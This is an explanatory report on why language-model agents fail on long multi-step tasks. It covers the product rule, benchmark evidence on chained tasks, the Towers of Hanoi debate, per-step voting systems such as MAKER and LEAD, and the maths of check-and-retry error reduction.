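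METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. If the curve keeps its shape, each horizon stays a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so they would all grow at the same rate. But that fraction is still unknown for the 99% horizon, and a customer who needs 99% reliability today has to know whether to give an agent tasks that take ten minutes or ten seconds.

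METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Even then, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The tasks would have to be varied because an agent that passes 300 similar ones may still fail on an unfamiliar one. They would also have to be nearly free of faults. If broken files or wrong answer keys made 2% of them impossible, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

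## Do long tool-using tasks fail the way the product rule predicts?

METR's short and long tasks involve different work, so its curves can't show whether long tasks fail simply because they have more steps. A better test is to give an agent the same work both in pieces and as a whole. If an agent can make each of four separate code repairs 80% of the time, the product rule predicts that it will make all four 41% of the time. An actual rate of 10% would mean that something about doing the repairs together makes the work harder, while 60% would mean that something makes it easier.

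Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, recommend this comparison under three conditions. The agent must use the same model, tools and software in both versions. The tester must decide beforehand where each piece starts and what the agent knows at that point. The tester must also multiply within each task before averaging across tasks, because a product of averages differs from an average of products. Even then, a gap between prediction and result doesn't show what caused it.

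### Chains that beat the prediction

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) came close to meeting these conditions in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, which makes software for APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. Their test uses 13 simulated business systems. In a typical task, a nightly download has failed because an access token expired. The agent must get a new token, fetch the current reading from the right address, and report its value and reference number. To pass, it must leave the system in the right state and give an answer that is correct in every field.

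A language model generated each world one subtask at a time, starting each subtask from the state left by a successful run of the previous one. Every subtask appears both alone and in chains of up to 20 subtasks. Nineteen models attempted each solo task and each chain five times.

The models passed 92.9% of solo tasks and 74.4% of the 20-subtask chains. Wan and colleagues predicted a pass rate of only 41.4% for those chains by multiplying each model's solo success rates within each world. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%, so the gap grew with chain length.

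The 74.4% figure covers nine of the eleven full-length worlds. No model passed a 20-subtask chain in the other two, and including them lowers the figure to 60.9%. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on solo tasks, so the product rule predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains. It passed 72.7%, even with those two worlds included. Eleven worlds are a small sample, but the 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's pass rate runs from 45.5% to 90.9%, entirely above the prediction.

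### Were there really twenty steps?

Wan and colleagues suggest two explanations, the first of which is selective grading. The instruction for a chain describes a single goal, and the grader checks only the final answer, the final state and the earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent can pass without doing all 20 subtasks. Successful runs on the nine worlds took a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. If only six or seven subtasks of average reliability had been necessary, the product rule would have predicted roughly the models' actual success rate.

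Multiplying solo rates also overcounts the risk of a failed final answer. Each solo task ends with its own final answer, so the prediction includes 20 chances to get one wrong, while a chain has only one. Of the 219 failed runs on the nine worlds, 169 (77%) reached the right final state and failed only because the answer had a wrong value or a missing field, or because the agent never submitted it in the required form.

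The 74.4% excludes the two worlds where the grader checked intermediate steps most strictly, which were also the closest to requiring a full chain. A reference solution passes their chains, so they can be completed, but the instructions don't mention every step the grader checks. The models may have failed because the work was too hard or because the instructions left out required steps.

The other explanation is that subtasks succeed or fail together. The link has to be within a single run, because the prediction already accounts for differences between models and worlds by using a separate success rate for each model in each world. For example, suppose that in 5% of runs the agent starts by misreading the system's documentation and then fails every subtask, and that nothing else ever goes wrong. Solo tasks then succeed 95% of the time, and the product rule predicts 36% for a chain of 20.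 But the agent reads the documentation only once per chain, so chains also succeed 95% of the time.

Wan and colleagues' results don't separate the two explanations. A test could remove the first one by listing all 20 subtasks in the instructions and grading every one. Until someone runs that test, the 14-call median is a good reason to think selective grading accounts for much of the gap.

The failures were also concentrated in two of the nine worlds, which contained 167 of the 169 runs that failed only on the answer. The models passed 74.4% of the 20-subtask runs on average, but the published pass rates work out to 11% in those two worlds and about 92% in the other seven, which is close to the models' average on solo tasks. Lengthening the work twentyfold apparently did little harm in seven worlds, while the chains in the other two ended in something the models could rarely deliver.

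Repeated attempts at the same task also tended to have the same result. No model passed more than 89.0% of single attempts across the whole benchmark. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, a model with that pass rate would pass all five attempts on 56% of tasks. The best model passed all five on 86.1% of tasks.

### The claim that success falls faster

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) conclude the opposite, that agents' success falls faster than the product rule predicts. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with a total of 23,392 attempts. With the simpler of two agent programs, the models succeeded on 76.3% of tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% of those that would take 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% of those that would take 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% of those that would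 take two hours or more.

Khanal and colleagues assume that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones and long tasks four times as long. If so, the average success rate of 76.3% on short tasks predicts 58% on medium tasks (0.763²) and 34% on long ones (0.763⁴). The models did better than predicted on both. But raising an average to a power gives too low a prediction when models differ, so it is fairer to calculate a prediction for each model separately.

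| Model | Short tasks | Medium, predicted | Medium, actual | Long, predicted | Long, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 65.3% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
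| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Average | 76.3% | 62.1% | 59.8% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

On long tasks, only Qwen3 30B fell clearly short of the prediction. GLM-4.5 Air fell short by about two points, well within the margin of error, and the other eight models did better than predicted. Khanal and colleagues' claim that models fall short has more support on medium tasks, where Qwen3 30B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Nemo all did so by ten points or more. Their examples are Mistral Nemo on medium tasks and Qwen3 30B on long ones, the models with the largest shortfall at each length.

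The result also depends on the assumed lengths. A long task takes a person at least six times as long as the upper limit for a short task. Using a ratio of six lowers the average prediction for long tasks to 36%, which makes the models look even better by comparison. If length is counted in agent steps, a ratio of four fits the software examples, where fixing a small bug takes four to six steps and adding a login system takes 15 to 25. That ratio doesn't fit document processing, where a short file conversion takes three to five steps and some tasks that take a person most of an hour take an agent only four to eight.

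The scores for partial completion show this difference. Between short and very long tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Overall success rose slightly from long tasks to very long ones, which also suggests that the groups differ in more than length, since under the product rule adding steps can never raise the chance of success. Khanal and colleagues also stopped attempts that used too many steps or too much input, or that kept repeating a call, and longer tasks are more likely to reach at least the first two limits.

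### Correlation works the other way

Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed faster decline to *correlated errors*, meaning that an agent that has made one mistake tends to make more. In their formula, this correlation lowers the chance of a flawless run, but it should raise it. If two steps each fail in 10% of attempts and the errors are independent, both steps succeed in 81% of attempts. If the errors always occur in the same attempts, that figure rises to 90%, because fewer attempts contain an error.

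As further evidence, they report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of attempts at short tasks and 25% of attempts at very long ones. But a failure in the first subtask can't come from mistakes in earlier ones, so the first subtask is probably just harder in very long tasks.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, similarly suggests that long runs fail faster than a constant hazard rate predicts because agents can rarely detect and undo an early error. But the product rule already assumes that agents never recover from errors, so a lack of recovery can lower the success rate to the rule's prediction but not below it.

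Success falls below the prediction only if steps become less reliable in longer runs, even when every earlier step has succeeded. Long inputs can have this effect, as in the running-sum experiments. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) reports a pilot in which workflows made of several model calls did worse than multiplying the accuracies of single calls predicted. Workflows that used only leading models succeeded 27.8% of the time, against a prediction of 43.1%, and workflows that mixed in cheaper models succeeded 25.0% of the time, against a prediction of 77.5%. This evidence is weak because the pilot estimated the accuracy of single calls from just 21 tasks and had an acknowledged confound.

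### Building on one's own work

Programming gives stronger evidence that earlier work can harm later work. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test with 304 software bugs arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from code with all earlier bugs correctly fixed, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. When agents continued from their own changes, nearly half of their failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same agent could fix when it started from correct code.

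Peng and colleagues also cite SWE-Milestone, a test in which agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of a software project. When agents worked continuously on the same code, the best score was 38%. On one project, a single agent's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These large drops don't show that the product rule overestimates the chance of a flawless chain. If an agent's first fix is wrong and causes its second to fail, the chain had already failed at the first. Testing for an overestimate requires looking only at later bugs that the agent reached with all its earlier fixes correct. If its success rate were still lower there, perhaps because a working fix had left the code hard to change, multiplying the separate success rates would overestimate the chance of a flawless chain. Peng and colleagues recommend measuring this rate. For someone who would be glad to have most of the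 bugs fixed, though, the drop is a serious loss whatever its cause.

The contrast with the API chains may come from how much each step depends on earlier work. Wan and colleagues' subtasks depend on each other only occasionally, so an agent can often ignore what happened ten subtasks ago, while a programmer has to work with all the code that earlier changes left behind.

### Different breaking points

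In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues used a benchmark called HORIZON to compare four kinds of work: using websites, giving commands to an operating system, querying databases and controlling a simulated robot. They lengthened the tasks by inserting steps that an agent couldn't skip or by joining separate tasks together. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both models from 2025, at each length.

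In general, success held steady or fell slowly as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The number of subtasks at which it dropped varied by the type of task. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites and much later for operating systems and databases. Robot tasks got much harder with even small extensions.

Under the product rule, success falls fastest over the first actions and more slowly after that. HORIZON's charts could show a slow decline followed by a sharp drop even if the rule holds, because they count levels, and some levels can add more actions than others. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable per action and each level doubles the number of actions, from 4 to 128. Its success rate goes 96%, 92%, 85%, 72%, 53%, 28%. On a chart of levels this looks like a sudden breakdown, although the error rate per action never changes. Checking the rule would require plotting success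 against the number of actions each task needs.

Multiplication is less likely to explain the researchers' robotics example, in which a robot may reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely when a task has three steps. With 95% reliability per step, it should complete three steps 86% of the time. The longer task must require something the single move didn't, such as clearing a space before stacking the blocks. The HORIZON researchers found that planning mistakes and forgotten instructions accounted for a larger share of failures as tasks got longer. They relied on labels from a language model, whose judgements agreed well with a person's on 40 runs. Step reliability measured on short tasks can miss almost all such mistakes.

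### One mistake leads to another

Agents can also go wrong suddenly after working well for a long time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The individual decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, as Wang and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Every model had runs that derailed. Typically the agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then got stuck in irrelevant loops or gave up on the business. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, failed badly in some runs and did very well in others.

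The breakdowns generally came well after the model's input had filled up, so a full input was not the immediate cause. These are old models, and newer ones may derail less often, but such work is still hard for them. In *AutoVend* (2026), where one agent manages 20 machines and a shared warehouse, four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program. Poor results don't necessarily mean that a run derailed, however.

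Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical work that agents do with tools such as calendars, email and databases. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. After an agent used a tool outside the list, the chance that its next call would also be outside the list rose by 22.7 percentage points, to more than double the usual rate.

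Using an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake, and some tasks may call for several in a row, so part of this pattern could exist without one call influencing the next. Lee also compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. The tool choices in the two groups were statistically indistinguishable halfway through, and a clear gap appeared only after about three quarters of the run. Lee takes this as evidence that agents drift off course gradually. But the gap could also appear because agents that are already failing start trying unusual tools when the usual ones haven't worked.

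Other studies find similar clusters. In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027) tracked what customer service agents in a simulated shop appeared to believe about the state of the orders. Errors in those beliefs came in longer bursts than independent errors would. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools. In 48.6% of failed runs, the agent kept calling tools intensively after an error without recovering.

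### How clustered errors can mean more successes

Errors lead to more errors, yet agents sometimes beat the product rule. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose agents make 1,000 runs of 20 steps each and get 5% of all the steps wrong. That is 1,000 errors, or one per run on average.

| | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error after a correct step | 5% | 2.6% |
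| Chance of an error after an error | 5% | 50% |
| Total errors in 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with no errors | 358 | 572 |
| Average errors in each of the other runs | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Both agents have a step reliability of 95%, so the product rule predicts a success rate of 36% for each. The agent with clustered errors completes 57% of its runs without an error, because its errors fall in fewer runs. Those runs have nearly one and a half times as many errors as the other agent's failed runs.

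As with the imitation learner, the average over all steps understates how reliable the agent is while it is still on course. A tester who counted only the steps that followed a correct step would measure 97.4%, and raising that figure to the 20th power gives 59%, close to the true rate.

The clustering of errors also matters to the people who handle the failures. One wrong entry is easy to fix, but an agent that misreads an order's status can spend the rest of the run acting on that mistake. But a run with many errors may be easier to notice and stop. Lee estimates that if the third of Toolathlon runs with the least typical tools were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points.

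## Can voting on every step make a million-step task succeed?

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that unreliable parts can make a reliable machine. Suppose a part gives the wrong signal 1% of the time. Three copies do the same job, and a fourth part passes on whichever signal at least two of them give. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail at once, which happens about 0.03% of the time if they fail independently.

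The part that takes the vote can fail too. If it also fails 1% of the time, the signal it passes on is wrong slightly more than 1% of the time, which is no better than a single part. But each vote also removes most of the errors from earlier stages of the machine, so the error rate stays near 1% however many stages there are, instead of rising with each one. By using many copies instead of three, von Neumann could make the chance that the whole machine fails as small as he liked. This works only if the parts fail less often than a certain threshold. A part that takes a three-way vote, for example, must fail less than one time in six. Above that rate, the signal ends up right only about half the time after many rounds of voting.

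Language models are unreliable parts in this sense. In November 2025, researchers used voting to help a language model complete more than a million dependent steps without a mistake. They chose a puzzle that Apple researchers had used in June to argue that such models have basic limits in their reasoning.

### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

The Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Two disks take three moves: the small one to the middle peg, the large one to the third peg, and the small one on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. A stack of n disks therefore takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

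In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move of a Tower of Hanoi solution in one answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and with a few more they never succeeded. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Near the point of collapse, they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more.

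Each added disk doubles the length of the task, so the product rule predicts something close to a sudden drop to zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time and never solved the nine-disk puzzle. A success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves corresponds to a step reliability of 99.3%. At that reliability, the model would solve nine disks 3.3% of the time, and a batch of 25 attempts would have about a 40% chance of containing no success.

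However, a constant error rate doesn't explain where the first mistakes occurred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, but with twelve disks it went wrong before the 50th. At a constant error rate, it would have made its first mistake at about the same point in both puzzles, so it must have been less reliable per move on the larger one.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. Some models stopped partway, saying they wanted to avoid making the answer too long. Automatic scoring can't distinguish this from a failure to find the solution. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in a small number of trials. Another puzzle in the Apple study, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution at its larger sizes.

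But Lawsen himself calculated that a full list of moves would fit within the models' output limits up to 12 or 13 disks, so those limits can't explain a collapse at eight. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that, with ten disks, the models typically made their first mistake within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves. They also dropped the unsolvable river puzzles and pointed out that the models mostly failed even on a solvable one that takes 11 moves.

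In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long answers were the problem. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking any rule.

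Sinha and colleagues see the Apple results as failures of execution, because the models followed a correct plan for many moves before they went wrong. If they are right, a system that makes each move more reliable should be able to solve much larger puzzles with the same model.

### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built such a system, called MAKER, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. MAKER calls the model separately for each move and gives it the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which a program copies into the next call.

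The model's input never includes its earlier answers, so its accuracy can't drop because the input grows long or contains past mistakes, both of which lowered accuracy in the running-sum task. But a wrong position would still carry over into every later call, and MAKER can't go back and correct it.

MAKER samples each move several times and counts identical answers to prevent wrong positions. It stops sampling as soon as one answer is k votes ahead of every other. An ordinary program counts the votes, so MAKER avoids von Neumann's problem of a vote-counter that fails as often as the other parts. MAKER also discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format and samples again.

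### How many votes does each step need?

Suppose each call gives the right answer with chance p, and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for voting, because different wrong answers would split the incorrect votes.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It has k more right votes than wrong ones. Now swap every vote, so that right becomes wrong and wrong becomes right. In the swapped sequence the wrong answer wins, and the original is more likely than the swapped one by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, since all the other votes cancel out. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. As a probability, this is

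chance that a step succeeds = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a model is right 99% of the time, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1, and each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of choosing the correct answer by 99. The table applies this to the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Average errors in the whole task | Chance of no errors |
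|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

To find the lead needed for a task of n steps and a target success rate s, set the average number of errors, n × ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, equal to −ln(s) and solve for k:

k ≈ ln(n / −ln(s)) / ln(p / (1 − p))

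rounded up to a whole number. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, k grows very slowly. With p at 0.99 and a target of 95%, a million steps need a lead of four and a billion steps need a lead of six.

Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with chance p and lowers it by one with chance 1 − p, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) calls per step, and the whole task of n steps takes about n × k/(2p − 1). Since k grows with ln(n), the total number of calls grows as n × ln(n). The calls for one step can run at the same time, so the time taken grows only in proportion to n.

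The next table shows the cost of the 20-disk puzzle for models of different reliability, with a target success rate of 95%.

| Chance that one call is right | Lead required | Calls per step | Calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |

In theory, even a model that is right only 60% of the time could solve the puzzle, though it would need about 50 times as many votes as a model that is right 99% of the time. In this worst case, voting helps only if the model is right more than 50% of the time. Below 50%, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

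Voting can add reliability with little extra computation if its assumptions hold. When each call is right 99% of the time, one more call per step divides the error rate by 99, which adds about two nines. The power law for models that reason in image frames implies that one extra nine would take about 600 times as many parameters.

### Why each vote should cover a small step

The same model could write out a block of moves in each answer, and MAKER could vote on whole blocks, but two answers would count as the same only if they agreed on every move. Voting on blocks of m moves multiplies the cost by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula. For a model that gets 99% of single moves right, blocks of ten moves cost only about 9% more than single moves, blocks of 100 cost 2.7 times as much, and blocks of 1,000 cost about 23,000 times as much. The model hardly ever gets all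 1,000 moves right, so a correct answer almost never receives a second vote.

Sinha and colleagues gained less from combining parallel outputs of the same model than from using a larger model. Voting on outputs that each cover many steps would help little, because the outputs would rarely match. Even voting on one step at a time can fail if every sample continues from the same long history, because whatever makes one sample wrong is likely to make the others wrong too.

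### The million-step run

Before attempting the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on random samples of moves. The rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, unlike in the Apple study, where the models wrote the whole solution in one answer. Some relatively small non-reasoning models were about as accurate on single moves as more advanced reasoning models. The researchers chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models. An expensive reasoning model would have cost more in total even if it had never made an error.

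To check whether the errors were independent, they also ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it got no move wrong both times. They aimed for a 95% chance of success and calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough. By the formula, this holds if no more than about one call in 274 is wrong.

MAKER then completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without an error. Three votes settled the great majority of moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with further rounds of voting. A simpler rule, which accepts the first answer to receive three votes, would also have produced a perfect solution.

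This was a single run, but it contained more than a million votes. If an average of one decision in 350,000 had been wrong, a run would have been perfect only 5% of the time. The true error rate was therefore probably lower, at least for this puzzle. Without voting, a model that is wrong once in a thousand moves would have made about a thousand errors.

### A step that took 18 votes

The 10,241st move needed 18 votes, far more than any other. If each call independently had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a move like this would occur less than once in a trillion such runs. The model's error rate must have been unusually high for this position.

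The pegs held these disks, listed from bottom to top:

| Peg | Disks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 12, 1 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 14, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |

The previous move had put disk 1 on peg 0, so the only correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In many of its answers, the model treated disk 14 as the top of peg 2, apparently because disk 14 comes first in the list, and moved disk 13 onto it.

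The wrong answers were split, with some listing disk 13 at the bottom of peg 2 and others listing it at the top. The move was the same in both, but MAKER compares the whole answer, including the new position, so it counted them as two different answers. The right answer therefore needed a lead over each one separately. When the researchers drew more samples afterwards, the right answer's lead kept growing.

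Errors here were correlated across attempts at the same step, and discarding suspicious answers was partly meant to guard against this. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. In one such answer, the model treated a disk as free to move even though a smaller one was on top of it. It found three legal moves when there should have been only one under the strategy, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the output limit.

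Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The benefit was fewer moves for which the first two votes were both wrong. With independent errors, the whole run should have had one or two such moves. There were many more when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when they discarded both. Meyerson and colleagues think this filtering may be essential on long tasks. They also suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that an unlucky phrasing doesn't cause the same error in every call.

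### When the majority is wrong

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen. The table shows how a larger lead affects a single step in the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree.

| Chance that one call is right | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 10 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 23% | 2% |

Suppose a model is right 99.9% of the time on every step of a million-step task except one, where it is right 40% of the time. Its average reliability is still 99.9%, so the formula predicts a 99.9% success rate with a lead of three votes. The true rate is 23%, and requiring a longer lead lowers it further. A test on 10,000 random steps would miss the bad step 99% of the time. Without voting, ordinary errors are so numerous that uneven reliability within a chain hardly matters. Voting removes those errors, so success depends almost entirely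 on the few least reliable steps.

The ambiguous wedding date is a step of this kind. If a model usually reads 6/7 as 7 June and the host meant 6 July, asking it ten more times and taking the most common answer will probably still give 7 June.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a second puzzle from the Apple study. A row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to swap places by sliding into an empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. With n checkers on each side, the puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy, made a separate call for each move and required a lead of three votes, as in MAKER. The model solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 checkers on each side (143 moves), but only 16% of the time with 12 (168 moves).

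The approach that had worked for a million moves in one puzzle therefore mostly failed within 168 moves in another. The errors were distributed differently in the two puzzles. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 had the same problem on larger boards.

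The mistakes were mostly in writing down the new position. When a checker joined a long row of the same colour, the model tended to write one checker too many or too few, because checkers of the same colour were all written as the same letter. In the Towers of Hanoi each disk has its own number, which makes such mistakes less likely. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, which might prevent errors that no number of votes could correct, but they haven't tested it.

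The hard moves also differed from model to model, so a vote among several models might correct a mistake that one of them makes consistently, as long as the others don't share it.

LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's own method, keeps the same model but varies where it starts. If the first calls disagree about a move, the model predicts the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it. Each prediction counts as a vote on the disputed move, but the one from the earlier position counts only if it agrees with the move already made. Starting earlier helped GPT-5.2 on its hardest move with 15 checkers on each side. The model was right 50% of the time from the position itself, 74% from one move earlier and 100% from two moves earlier.

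With LEAD, o4-mini's success rate rose from 76% to 100% with 11 checkers on each side and from 16% to 56% with 12. LEAD used about four times as many tokens as plain voting. The comparison didn't include MAKER's filter for suspicious answers. Nobody knows whether the filter would have caught these errors, since a short, neatly formatted answer can still leave out a checker.

LEAD's own weak point is that it accepts a move immediately if all the initial calls agree. With GPT-5.2 and 17 checkers on each side, 17 initial calls agreed on a wrong move so often that the method would have failed almost every time. It took 70 initial calls to make disagreement likely enough.

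### What other tasks would need

MAKER's prompt included the strategy, so the experiment tested only execution. Language models usually propose that strategy themselves when asked, which reduces the advantage of supplying it. But in most real tasks, an agent has to decide what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues began to address this with multiplication. In their extended system, some calls split a problem into two simpler ones, others solved the pieces, and others voted on the proposed splits and answers. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time.

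A model also has to receive everything it needs for the next step. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the information lost between calls and concludes that, over a million steps, the rates of voting error and information loss must each be about one in a million or less. If a handover dropped a necessary detail once in 10,000 steps, the task would almost certainly fail even if every vote were correct. MAKER avoids this problem because the position of 20 disks fits in a few lines of text. A person arranging a trip could list every booking in the same way, but the state of a large software project includes all of its code and the reasons behind it, and passing on a summary of those is much riskier.

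Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. MAKER checks for an exact match, which works for a move in a puzzle but not for a paragraph or a piece of code, since two correct versions may share few words. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) splits tasks into units small enough that agents' answers can be compared and put to a majority vote. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes an alternative for physics problems. The model writes four solutions to a subproblem, compares them in pairs, and writes a corrected solution from each pair until one is left. The idea is that it is easier to find which of two conflicting solutions is wrong than to judge one solution alone. But the model that merges the solutions can make mistakes, so in this system, as in von Neumann's machine, an unreliable part takes the vote.

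Finally, solving the Towers of Hanoi doesn't require a language model for each move. The models in Lawsen's test wrote a program for the 15-disk puzzle in under 5,000 tokens, and a computer can run such a program at almost no cost. MAKER made more than three million model calls. Meyerson and colleagues answer that they used the puzzle to test how long a chain of model calls can get, not to find its solution. Still, the features that made the puzzle suitable for voting (a fixed rule, a complete description of the position and one correct answer) also make it easy to program. Voting is more useful for steps that are too irregular for a program but whose answer repeated calls will state the same way, such as finding the date in a wedding invitation.

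## How far do checks, retries and repairs lower the error rate?

Voting compares a model's outputs only with each other, so it can't correct a step on which the model usually gives the same wrong output. A *checker* is anything that accepts or rejects each output separately, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model. When it rejects an output, the agent can try the step again. How much retrying helps depends mainly on how many wrong outputs the checker accepts.

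### The check-and-retry formula

Suppose a model gets a step right 95% of the time, and a checker rejects 95% of wrong outputs and no right ones. Of 10,000 outputs, 9,500 are right and 500 are wrong. The checker accepts all 9,500 right ones and 25 of the wrong ones. The model retries the other 475, with the same chances, until the checker accepts an output. The error rate therefore falls from 5% to 25 in 9,525, or 0.26%.

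In general, if p is the step reliability and d is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects,

remaining error rate = (1 − p)(1 − d) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The denominator is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, so one divided by it gives the average number of attempts, which here is only 1.05 per step. The table shows the effect for a model with a step reliability of 95%.

| Wrong outputs caught (d) | Remaining error rate | Chance that 100 steps all succeed | Step horizon at 50% |
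|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.6% | 13.5 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 7.4% | 27 |
| 80% | 1.04% | 35% | 66 |
| 95% | 0.26% | 77% | 264 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 95% | 1,317 |

Unlike voting, checking can help even when the model is usually wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time and all its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its success rate to 23%. A checker that catches 95% of wrong outputs raises it from 40% to 93%.

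### False alarms

Checkers also reject some right outputs. If f is the share of right outputs rejected, p in the formula becomes p(1 − f). Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive this version and point out that it is simplest in terms of odds. Checking divides the odds of an error by

(1 − f) / (1 − d)

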